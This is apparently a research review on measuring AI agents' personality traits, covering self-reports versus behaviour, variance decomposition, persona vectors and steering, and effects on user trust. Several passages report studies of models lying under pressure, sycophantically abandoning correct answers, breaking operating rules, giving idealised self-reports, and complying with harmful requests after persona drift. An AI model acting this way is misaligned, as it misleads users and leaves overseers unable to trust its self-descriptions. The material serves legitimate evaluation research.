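The average correlation across the five scales is more precise than any single correlation. Its 95% interval runs from −.07 to .18, so on average these scales predict people's ratings weakly at best. But 25 models are too few to conclude that any particular scale is useless, or that verbosity is the one that predicts ratings.

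### Explanations for the gap

Larger samples have not strengthened the case for the Big Five. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models doing programming, research, customer dialogue and other work. They kept only features of behaviour that were stable within a task, carried over between tasks and differed between models. These features formed six traits, including planful, talkative and energetic.

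The average absolute correlation between the six traits and self-reported Big Five scores was .11. With 80 models, chance alone would give about .09. Extraversion and the energetic trait ought to be related, but their correlation was .07. The energetic trait is based on counts of types of words, so it may not quite match what people mean by extraversion. Still, a small sample is unlikely to explain the near-zero results.

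Self-reports may fail to predict behaviour because the models behave alike, but this explains the results of some studies better than others. In STAR, even on dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of more than 83% of a group of ten models from different product lines chose the same option, which left little difference for self-reports to predict. But people could tell Contreras's more guarded models from the less guarded ones fairly reliably, and the models' self-reports still did not reflect the difference.

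The wrong choice of traits could still explain why models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly. Contreras replaced the human vocabulary but did not remove response bias. Zhao and colleagues found traits in the models' own behaviour but compared them with a human questionnaire. A more decisive study would combine the two approaches, using balanced questions about behaviours known to differ between models.

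Broad traits also predict narrow behaviour poorly in people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research by Dang, King and Inzlicht, who found that questionnaires and behavioural tasks meant to measure the same thing correlate at only about 0 to .20. People might therefore barely meet the standard set by Han and colleagues' tasks. More specific questions may help, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that stated intentions about a particular task could predict behaviour where the Big Five did not. However, the breadth of the traits cannot explain the mismatch in STAR, where every scenario was based on the statement it tested.

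The remaining explanation is that training teaches models how an AI assistant should describe itself, separately from how each model behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this most directly. They used nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked six smaller models and three leading ones to predict how often they would show each behaviour in different situations, and tested the leading models both with and without reasoning.

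When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at .04, and their predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated at .16. Showing them the exact test questions raised these correlations to .24 and .28. The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at .35. The only clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

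These correlations show whether a model's self-reports predict the situations in which it will misbehave, while Contreras's show whether self-reports rank models correctly. Self-reports could fail at both for the same reason. If every model describes a generic, somewhat idealised assistant, the differences between their descriptions will reveal little about how their behaviour differs. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other models predicted where a model would misbehave (*r* = .53) much better than the model's own self-reports did.

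In tests of whether agents broke their operating rules, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there were individual differences that a self-description could have captured. Models also have trouble describing their priorities in medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred from models' diagnostic decisions how the models weighed different outcomes, and found significant weaknesses in the models' own accounts of those preferences.

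Some of the mismatch may come from forcing models to state preferences they do not have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas. The two matched considerably better when models could stay neutral about their values. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, so many did that the correlation fell to zero or below.

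Models can describe some of their own behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues gave models extra training in particular behaviours. The models could then describe those behaviours, although nobody had trained them to describe them. A tendency that training has just instilled may be much easier for a model to report than the small differences between ordinary assistants.

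Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models self-knowledge by training each one on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions were partly out of date. A developer using this method would have to measure the behaviour again to check the self-report, which would make the self-report unnecessary.

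## Separating stable dispositions from reactions to context

Suppose an AI support agent grants a customer a refund one day after the 30-day limit. The model may tend to give way, the company's instructions may put customer satisfaction first, or the customer may have mentioned a funeral. Repeating the same message under the same instructions would probably get the same answer without showing which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher has to test several models in the same set of contexts and check which differences between the models persist across contexts.

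### Dividing up the variation

Classical test theory has a single error term, so it can't distinguish a model that answers erratically from one that responds predictably to different prompts. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, gives each source of variation its own term:

score = overall mean + model + context + model-by-context + error

Suppose raters' agreeableness scores average 3.5 over all models and contexts, and the support agent's model averages 3.8, so its model term is +0.3. Angry customers lower the models' scores by 0.4 on average, which is the context term. Adding both terms to the overall average gives this model an expected score of 3.4 with angry customers. If it averages 4.0 over many of them, its model-by-context term is +0.6, because anger affects it differently from the other models. A single reply to an angry customer that scores 3.9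 then has an error of −0.1.

The variance of each term is a variance component, the part of the variation in scores that comes from one source. For comparing models that all face the same contexts, with one run in each, the theory gives this coefficient:

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + (model-by-context variance + error variance) / number of contexts)

It runs from 0 to 1 and can be read like a reliability. The variance of the context term does not appear, because a difficult context that lowers every model's score equally leaves their order unchanged. With an invented model variance of .10, a model-by-context variance of .30 and an error variance of .20, the coefficient depends on the number of contexts as follows:

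| Number of contexts | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 / (.10 + .50) | .17 |
| 5 | .10 / (.10 + .10) | .50 |
| 20 | .10 / (.10 + .025) | .80 |

Repeating the test in one context is much less useful. Twenty runs reduce the error variance from .20 to .01 but leave the model-by-context variance at .30, so the coefficient is .10 / .41, or .24. A second set of 20 runs in the same context would not reveal this problem, because it would correlate with the first at about .98.

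Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the same problem with simulated data of models rating the politeness of language learners' requests. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed at about .93. When differences between prompts and models were counted as error, the coefficient for a single rating was .74, and five runs raised it only to .78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models gave .88. Although the models in this example are the raters rather than the thing being measured, the arithmetic is the same.

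Large interactions between the respondent and the test also occur in people. A person's score on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score requires many tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence as the most important empirical result for such tests.

The evaluator also has to decide which contexts the score should cover. If the manager will use the agent in one product with fixed instructions, the manager wants to know how each model responds to those instructions, so the model-by-context variance counts as signal. The coefficient is then (.10 + .30) / .60, or .67, for a single run in that product and .91 for five runs. Testing in the intended product is therefore far more efficient than testing in general, but the result may no longer hold once the company rewrites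 the instructions.

If the manager needs an agent that scores above 4, and not just the most agreeable one available, the context variance also matters, because an easy set of contexts could raise every model's score above 4. With a context variance of .20, the coefficient over 20 contexts falls from .80 to .74 when judging a model's absolute level.

Neither coefficient shows that the score is valid, because a stable bias counts as signal. In Kishore's example, the models rewarded longer answers more than human raters did, but neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with people revealed this bias.

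### Why the next act stays hard to predict

The invented variances also show how a dependable average can go with unpredictable behaviour. Suppose the manager somehow knew every model's exact average over all contexts. In any one new context, that average would account for .10 of the .60 variance between models, so it would correlate with a single act at

√(.10 / .60) = .41

An average measured over 20 contexts is slightly less accurate than the agent's true average. It would correlate at .37 with the agent's next act, but at .80 with an average over 20 other contexts. The person–situation debate reached the same compromise, that traits predict people's typical behavior much better than what they do on a single occasion.

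Whether .37 is good enough depends on how many interactions the average is used to predict. A company that handles 10,000 refund requests a year will pay out more if it picks the model with the higher average, but a customer who contacts the agent once can learn little from that average about the reply they will get.

### Repeatability in animals

Biologists have long had to measure personality in individuals that can't describe themselves. They observe the same animals several times and calculate repeatability:

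repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

A trait has high repeatability in an animal population if each individual behaves consistently and the individuals differ from each other. If every hen in a flock is equally cautious every day, caution has no repeatability, even though each hen is consistent.

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, collected 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species and found an average of .37. Aggression and mating behaviour were among the most repeatable, and activity and mate preference among the least. Repeatability was higher when observations were less than a year apart, although this was clear only after they removed two unusually large studies.

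The average of .37 describes a single observation, so it should be compared with the .17 for one context in the invented example, not the .80. The .37 is also a demanding benchmark for a model. An animal's hunger, its age and the weather all change between observations, so repeatability often includes consistency across situations that nobody recorded, as Bell and colleagues note. A model in a fresh conversation starts from the same state every time, which makes high repeatability over identical prompts much easier to achieve. A fair comparison would change the instructions, the customer and the topic between observations.

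Researchers must also decide whether the total variance should include the variance caused by context. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, recommend excluding it if it is a by-product of the study, such as a difference between two observers, and generally including it if it reflects a real influence on behaviour. In the invented example, including a context variance of .20 lowers the repeatability from .17 to .13. Many published estimates exclude this variance only because standard software does so by default, which makes it risky to compare a model's repeatability with an animal's.

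Animals' behaviour is also less repeatable when the context changes. In *Commercial laying hens exhibit long-term consistent individual differences and behavioural syndromes*, the vertical distance hens moved in their housing had a repeatability of .66 over time but .48 across contexts.

Individual differences can persist even when behaviour changes between contexts. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, O'Connell-Rodwell, Berezin and colleagues (2024) watched 34 males at a Namibian waterhole over five seasons. Five of ten kinds of behaviour, including aggression and friendly contact, were consistent within individuals, but the elephants also behaved differently when younger males or the most dominant and best-connected male were present. Bell and colleagues explain that a behaviour can remain repeatable while the environment changes it, provided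 that individuals respond in a similar way. Differences in how they respond lower repeatability, and the model-by-context term captures the same kind of differences between AI models.

### Treating the variation as part of the trait

Two theories of human personality treat some of the variation around a person's average as part of the trait, whereas this report has so far treated all variation around a model's average as evidence against the trait.

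Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but less often than an introvert. Whole trait theory grew out of this idea and adds an account of what causes the distribution, such as a person's goals and how they interpret each situation.

An evaluator can measure an agent's trait as a distribution by rating a large sample of its real replies, drawn in proportion to how often each kind of situation comes up, and recording the spread and extremes as well as the average. One agent might score between 3.6 and 4.0 for warmth in every reply. Another might score 4.5 in four replies out of five and 1 in the fifth. Both average 3.8, but the second would leave a fifth of its customers feeling insulted. To check whether the distribution is stable, the evaluator could compare the average, the spread and the share of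 very cold replies in two separate months.

In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality also consists of stable if–then patterns: if a certain kind of situation arises, then the person behaves in a certain way. These invented ratings of agreeableness show two agents with the same average and different patterns:

| Kind of customer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, request within the rules | 4.5 | 3.5 |
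| Polite, request outside the rules | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Angry, request within the rules | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Angry, request outside the rules | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Agent B rewards customers for shouting, but its average score doesn't show this. To detect such a pattern, an evaluator has to record the relevant features of each situation along with the behaviour, and use several different examples of each kind of situation. If the evaluator sends one angry message 30 times, the result may depend on a detail of that message rather than on anger. A good test would find the pattern in the replies to half of the messages and then use it to predict the replies to the rest.

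A stable pattern can improve predictions. Suppose that .20 of the .30 model-by-context variance recurs whenever the same kind of customer appears. Someone who knows both a model's average and its pattern could then account for (.10 + .20) / .60, or half, of the variance in a single act. The correlation between the prediction and that act would rise from .41, using the average alone, to .71.

The evaluator must give all the models the same instructions, since a company can write an if–then pattern into a prompt. If the instructions say to offer angry customers a voucher, most capable models will do so, and the pattern will reflect the trait the prompt assigned. An evaluator who adds enough "ifs" can also describe any sequence of replies as a pattern, so only successful predictions about new situations count as evidence for one. The unusual word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff found partly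 meet this standard, since ratings on one scale partly predicted ratings on another.

### When stated intentions predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues directly tested whether a link between a model's self-reports and its behavior holds when the conversation changes. They gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, versions of the four tasks that Han and colleagues used. The conformity task measured sycophancy.

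The researchers compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people's attitude to an action, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control shape their intention, which then leads to the action. The questions name a specific action and setting. For example, the researchers asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, much more strongly than broad traits usually do.

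Each task had two sets of questions about contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers combined these sets with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) to create 54 conditions per model. They then correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across those conditions. No prompt told the model to act consistently with its answers.

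When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged .40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. For the most predictive Big Five traits, the correlation with these tasks was only .06 to .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. About four would be expected to be significant by chance.

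The researchers then asked the questions in one conversation and ran the task in another, keeping the temperature, seed and system prompt the same. The table shows the correlations between the answers and behaviour. The answers describe the model's attitude to the policy in the honesty task and its intention in the other tasks. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour after answering the questions matched its behaviour in a fresh conversation.

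| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Most of the link remained for honesty, but none remained for sycophancy. The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped responses in conditions where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Psychologists sometimes find the same pattern in people who are trying hard to suppress a bias.

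Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model's answers and behaviour can agree. The first is a common cause, where something in the model shapes both, so they should still agree when measured in separate conversations. The second is priming, where the questions and the model's own answers remain in the conversation and push its behaviour in the same direction. For instance, a model that has just said it intends to defer when unsure may give way because that statement is still in the conversation, an effect that disappears without the statement.

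The sycophancy results fit priming. Models described their intentions fairly similarly in both arrangements (*r* = .59), so mainly their behaviour changed. In several models the behaviour reversed, with a correlation of −.96 for Qwen3-235B. Priming explains a correlation near zero more easily than a near-complete reversal, so another factor may also have contributed.

Priming also biases the comparison with the Big Five in favour of the intention questions. These questions described a policy for the task that followed, and the researchers found that models tended to adopt a policy simply because they had been asked about it. The Big Five questions contained no such hint. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, which is closer to how an evaluator would use a questionnaire, the intention questions still clearly predicted behaviour in the expected direction only on the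 honesty task.

The honesty result is limited evidence of a lasting disposition, because a disposition that is the same in all 54 conditions can't by itself produce a correlation across them. The common cause must have acted through something that varied, such as the system prompt or the policy in question. For example, one system prompt might make a model both value calibrated confidence and report its confidence more accurately. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the result provisional. Their check for answering habits compares a model's answers about opposite policies, and the two honesty policies are not opposites, so they could not run the check cleanly.

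When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell slightly, from .75 to .65, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3-235B's fell from .72 to −.14. Priming can explain why most of the other models lost the link when they could no longer see their earlier answers, but not why these two kept it. The developer does not seem to be the reason, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −.53 even within one conversation and Llama 4 Maverick lost its link. Llama 3.3's rise suggests that seeing its earlier answers had interfered with an existing link. With only two such models, any explanation is a guess until someone repeats the test with other tasks.

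The researchers also tried to give the models a more stable identity by having them play 30 characters. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. However, it did not produce a link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked one, and for honesty the correlation fell from .53 to .38. Han and colleagues' personas had also changed self-reports more than behaviour.

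All these correlations describe changes within a model. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that differences between models' self-reports corresponded to differences in their behaviour, and they consider self-reports useful for choosing a model. With 11 models, however, a correlation has to exceed about .60 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and Contreras found no dependable link between self-reports and behaviour across 25 models. It is safer for a manager to ask about the specific behaviour that matters and then test it in a new conversation.

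### Reading a trait from a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can look for a trait in its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, instead of in its answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method finds the direction automatically from just a description of the trait in ordinary language.

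Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. They described altruistic responses and had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas.
2. They obtained a response to each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five not to be.
3. Another model rated every response for altruism, and they kept the pairs in which the ratings fitted the instructions.
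4. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the average for the non-altruistic responses from the average for the altruistic ones.

The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of altruistic responses and those of other responses. To measure the trait in a new response, each of its activations is multiplied by the matching number in the vector, and the results are added up. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If altruistic responses average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). A new response with activations of (2.5, 1) then gets a reading of 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1, or 4, while one with (1, 1.5) gets 0.5.

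Instructions to be altruistic raised both the readings and the altruism ratings, but instructions to be selfish gave about the same readings as no instruction. The model may be selfish by default in these games, or selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in its activations.

Researchers can also add the vector to the model's activations while it is writing, which is called steering. When the model could share $100 with another player, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. This difference is evidence that the direction influences behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

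A reading or rating of the trait can still mislead evaluators about what the model does, because its wording may not match its choices. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's responses sound more forgiving, but in several games it made the model's choices less forgiving. In one game, the model wrote about rebuilding trust but cautiously sent about $30 to a partner who had betrayed it.

A model's activations can also give some warning of its later behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the activations of three open models in their usual role as an assistant with their activations when playing 275 characters. The difference gave a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual role. The researchers then asked a model to play a character and answer a harmless question, measured its activations along this direction, and followed up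 with a harmful request. The further the model was from its usual role on the harmless question, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with correlations of .39 to .52. Distance alone did not determine how harmful the answers were, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

These readings also depend on context. Lu and colleagues recorded conversations of up to 15 turns between the models and simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual role when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in the reading for the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. The reading thus depended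 more on what the user had just written than on the previous reading. In terms of whole trait theory, a single reading measures a momentary state, and only the distribution of readings over many conversations could describe a trait.

Prompts can also override steering, in which researchers shift a model's internal activations along a direction associated with a trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived directions for the Big Five traits by having Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters. Adjectives for the high and low ends of a trait separated well along these directions. Steering with them changed which statements about extraversion the model chose to describe itself, but it had no visible effect when the prompt contained a description of an extraverted character.

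Intervening on a model can sometimes counteract the effect of context. Lu and colleagues limited how far readings in several layers could fall from those of the usual role, which reduced harmful answers to prompts with dangerous personas by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. They intervened at every token, whereas Frising and Balcells intervened only at the last token of the prompt, which may partly explain why their results differ. Both results depend on the strength of the intervention as well as on any disposition of the model.

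A manager also can't compare models directly by these readings. Each model has its own activations, so a reading of 4 in one and 3 in another doesn't mean that the first is more altruistic. The readings need a common scale, and the obvious one is behaviour in the same situations, which again calls for the design with many models and contexts. The method also requires access to activations, which commercial developers rarely give their customers.

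It is also uncertain whether the Big Five traits are separate inside a model. Frising and Balcells found nearly independent directions for the five traits, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions depended on each other. If the directions overlap, steering a model to be more agreeable may also change its conscientiousness.

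Persona vectors are more useful for following one model over time or across prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they remain informative at different points in a model's training and after later training stages. A developer could therefore check that a vector still has the same effect after an update, then compare the model's trait scores in the same 20 contexts before and after it. A change in all 20 would suggest that the model's general tendency had changed, while a change in only a few would suggest a new reaction to those contexts.

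The vectors can also help separate a model's default traits from those that steering can bring out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It classed a trait as steerable if the model scored below 70 but steering raised the score by at least 10. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and collaborative, were natural in both models. Traits such as sycophancy and exaggeration were steerable.

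A trait that comes naturally to a model is not necessarily fixed. On a 100-point scale, a model that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a small gain may reflect the limit of the scale rather than a fixed trait. The scores also came from single questions, without a long conversation or a company's instructions. The method can also miss a direction that exists. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce the examples needed to find a direction for "evil", but a vector taken from a further-trained version of the model could still bring out the behaviour.

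## Whether an agent's traits predict user trust

A trait that is stable across contexts is useful to a customer support manager only if customers respond to it. To test whether customers place more trust in more agreeable support agents, a researcher needs to score each agent's agreeableness before customers use it, then separately measure how much they trust it. Few studies do both. Most researchers instead give one version of an agent a trait and another version the opposite trait, then compare average trust in the two. This shows whether changing a trait can change trust, but not whether a trait score can predict trust in agents that haven't been deliberately given extreme traits.

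### How researchers measure trust

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an agent. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, which cover different topics. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues introduced one scale, PT-LLM-8, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Respondents use it to judge the language model they use most. Its eight items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws.

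The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of .90 among 752 users in the United Kingdom, which implies an average correlation of about .53 between its eight items. People who considered a model truthful also tended to think it complied with the law, although few users can check whether it does. The total score may therefore reflect a generally good opinion of the model more than eight separate judgements.

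PT-LLM-8 measures perceived trustworthiness, a judgement about the model's qualities. Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish this from trust because people sometimes rely on a system they consider untrustworthy when they have no alternative. For example, a customer may be able to get a refund only through the support agent. Other people refuse to rely on a system they consider trustworthy.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-item scale of users' own attitudes, validated with 1,000 people in the United States. One part measures emotional closeness to language models, and another measures willingness to rely on them. Other researchers measure credibility, meaning how believable a particular piece of information seems. Results for one of these measures may not hold for the others.

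Researchers can also record what users do, such as whether they follow an agent's advice or check it first. More reliance isn't always better. In this invented example, two agents give the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, but one agent has a warmer manner:

| | Plain agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
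| All answers that users accept | 74 | 92 |
| Good decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) | 82 | 80 |

Users rely on the warm agent more but make slightly worse decisions with it. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the agent's reliability. An experiment can measure calibration only if the agent is sometimes wrong and the researchers know when.

### Scores taken before the conversation

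The study by Zou and colleagues (2024) is still the closest to the test the manager needs. They found that chatbots' self-reports were only weakly related to the traits users perceived and to the quality of the interaction. Interaction quality differs from trust, since a customer can enjoy a conversation and still check everything the agent said. Their chatbots were also different designs for a single model. Contreras's study is the nearest to a replication across models and showed a similarly weak link, but its participants rated the models' behaviour, not their own trust.

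The weak link between an agent's designed traits and the traits users perceive also limits any effect of the design on trust. In the study of dialogue indicators, designed and perceived agreeableness correlated at .26. If designed agreeableness affected trust only through users' perceptions, it would correlate with trust at just .13, even if perceived agreeableness correlated with trust at .50.

Some experiments with assigned traits allow a rough test of whether an agent's questionnaire scores predict user trust, because the researchers gave the agents a questionnaire to check that their prompts had worked. In *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with a GPT-5 chatbot for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. The prompt made the chatbot either extraverted or introverted, and either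 favourable or critical towards the topic.

On the extraversion items of the BFI-2, the extraverted version averaged 5.00 and the introverted version 1.13, almost as far apart as the scale allows. Users' trust averaged 3.42 out of 5 for the extraverted version and 3.37 for the introverted one, not a significant difference. Users did notice a difference between the chatbots, since they rated the extraverted one 0.39 points warmer, but it did not change their trust. The last step in the manager's chain of assumptions therefore fails for this trait.

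In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) varied all five traits together. They had 150 people in the United States spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a GPT-4o agent. The agent's traits were all low for a third of the participants, all medium for another third and all high for the rest. They replaced neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, so the "high" agent was calm as well as outgoing, kind, orderly and curious. In repeated questionnaires, the low and high agents always scored in the intended range, and the medium agent did so 90% of the time.

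Users trusted the medium agent most, rating it 5.79 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.52 for the high agent and 5.30 for the low one. Only the difference between medium and low was statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes medium expression as significantly better than both extremes, but the medium agent scored significantly higher than the high agent only on perceived intelligence and likeability.

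If trust peaks at the middle trait level, a higher score doesn't predict more trust. With the three levels coded as 1, 3 and 5, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about .09 between an agent's trait level and its users' trust. A developer who knew where the peak was could still find a score useful. But the experiment changed all five traits together, so it can't show which traits users responded to or whether each has its own peak.

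### Whether the agent should resemble the user

A trait might affect trust differently for different users. Psychologists have found that people tend to like others who resemble them, which suggests that customers should trust an agent more when it is about as outgoing or quiet as they are.

Rahman and Desai calculated how close each user's Big Five profile was to the agent's. Users with closer matches tended to trust the agent more (r = .29). However, most people's traits are nearer the middle of the scale than either end, so the medium agent resembled its users most, and 77% of the users in the best-matched group had talked with that agent. Once the researchers accounted for the agent's trait level, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a result of borderline significance. Users may have trusted the medium agent more because it resembled them, or because people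 of all kinds dislike extremes.

Eder and colleagues separated these explanations better by randomly assigning many more users to an extraverted or introverted chatbot. Matching the chatbot's extraversion to the user's did not increase trust. Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted chatbot about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one slightly less than extraverts did. The researchers suggest that an introverted user and an introverted chatbot may struggle to keep a conversation going, which could matter less when a customer only wants a refund.

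Sharing the user's opinion had a clearer effect on trust than matching extraversion, with standardised effects of .22 and −.07 respectively. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement went with about a fifth of a standard deviation more trust. The effect is modest, but it suggests a risk for developers who optimise for trust, since an agent can gain trust by telling users that they are right.

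The same experiment shows why researchers shouldn't substitute ratings for measures of behaviour. Participants rated chatbots that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but their opinions moved further towards chatbots that disagreed with them, partly because someone who already agrees has little room to move. The extraverted and introverted chatbots changed opinions by the same amount, about 0.20 points on a five-point scale.

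### Conscientious and agreeable agents

Conscientiousness has a much larger effect in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026). The researchers showed 190 people screenshots of chatbots answering three questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of a film. GPT-4 wrote a neutral answer to each question, then rewrote the answers to sound like a person high or low in one Big Five trait, under instructions to keep the information the same.

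Each participant saw three versions of the chatbot, which were high, neutral and low on a single trait and answered different questions. After each answer, participants rated its credibility out of 7 and then described the chatbot's personality. The table shows the average credibility of the high and low versions. The last column comes from an analysis that predicted credibility from all five perceived traits at once.

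| Trait | Credibility of high version | Credibility of low version | Coefficient for perceived trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | .443 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | .120 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | −.059 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | −.035 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | −.185 |

Conscientious and agreeable answers were more credible, and neurotic ones less so. The evidence that extraversion lowered credibility is weaker. The difference between the two versions was significant (*p* = .031) but would not remain so after correcting for tests of five traits, and the coefficient for perceived extraversion narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06). Openness had no clear effect.

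The coefficients may also be inflated because the same person rated both the trait and the credibility within a few minutes. Someone who likes an answer may rate it as credible and the chatbot as conscientious. If general liking accounted for 40% of the variation in each rating, the two would correlate at √.40 × √.40, or .40, even if the trait had no effect on credibility. To avoid this, researchers could have one group of users rate each agent's traits and another group rate their trust in it, then correlate the averages across many agents.

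The comparison between high and low versions avoids this problem because the researchers decided which version each participant saw. But the versions differed in length and content as well as tone. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones. The conscientious answers gave exact measurements and cooking times, while the careless recipe said to boil the pasta until it wasn't crunchy. They also suggested whole-wheat spaghetti as a healthier option and reminded travellers to reserve tours.

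Participants therefore had good reason to believe the conscientious chatbot more. Word count did not predict credibility, so the useful detail probably mattered more than the length. A developer might get much of the same benefit by telling an agent to give complete and precise answers, without mentioning personality. Similarly, the disagreeable chatbot belittled the film it was describing, which may have made its summary seem biased.

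*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) controlled the content more carefully in a study of 140 people with an average age of 66. Participants watched illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin reminded an older man about a chore or warned him of a hazard, and then explained why. Robin was high or low in either agreeableness or extraversion, with 35 people assigned to each version. In each scene, all four versions cited the same facts in the same synthetic voice. When the rubbish was due to go out, the agreeable Robin said it had thought a reminder might be helpful, while the disagreeable one told the man to take the rubbish out now.

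Participants reported more trust in the agreeable Robin. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the agreeable version would report more trust about two times in three. There was a similar effect on how much participants said they would rely on Robin. Because the facts were the same in both versions, this is better evidence than the screenshot study that an agreeable manner can itself raise trust. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

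Participants did not rate the agreeable version as more intelligent, which suggests that they weren't just giving it higher ratings on everything. But this evidence is limited because many of the intelligence ratings were already at the top of the scale.

Extraversion had no detectable effect on trust overall, but it affected how participants responded to Robin's evidence. Some explanations cited current sensor readings, and others cited what the man had previously told Robin. When Robin was reserved, trust was 0.31 points out of 5 higher for explanations that cited sensor readings than for those that cited past conversations. When Robin was outgoing, the type of explanation made almost no difference. An experiment that used only one type could therefore have reached a different conclusion about extraversion.

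### From an experiment to an ordinary product

Even a large experimental effect can be useless for choosing between similar models, and a manager is unlikely to be choosing between an agreeable agent and a rude one. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, for example, had identical agreeableness scores. In the screenshot study, the agreeable version's credibility was 1.02 points higher than the disagreeable version's on a 7-point scale. If the two versions were four points apart on an agreeableness questionnaire and the effect were linear, a difference of 0.1 between two ordinary models would change credibility by about 0.03 points.

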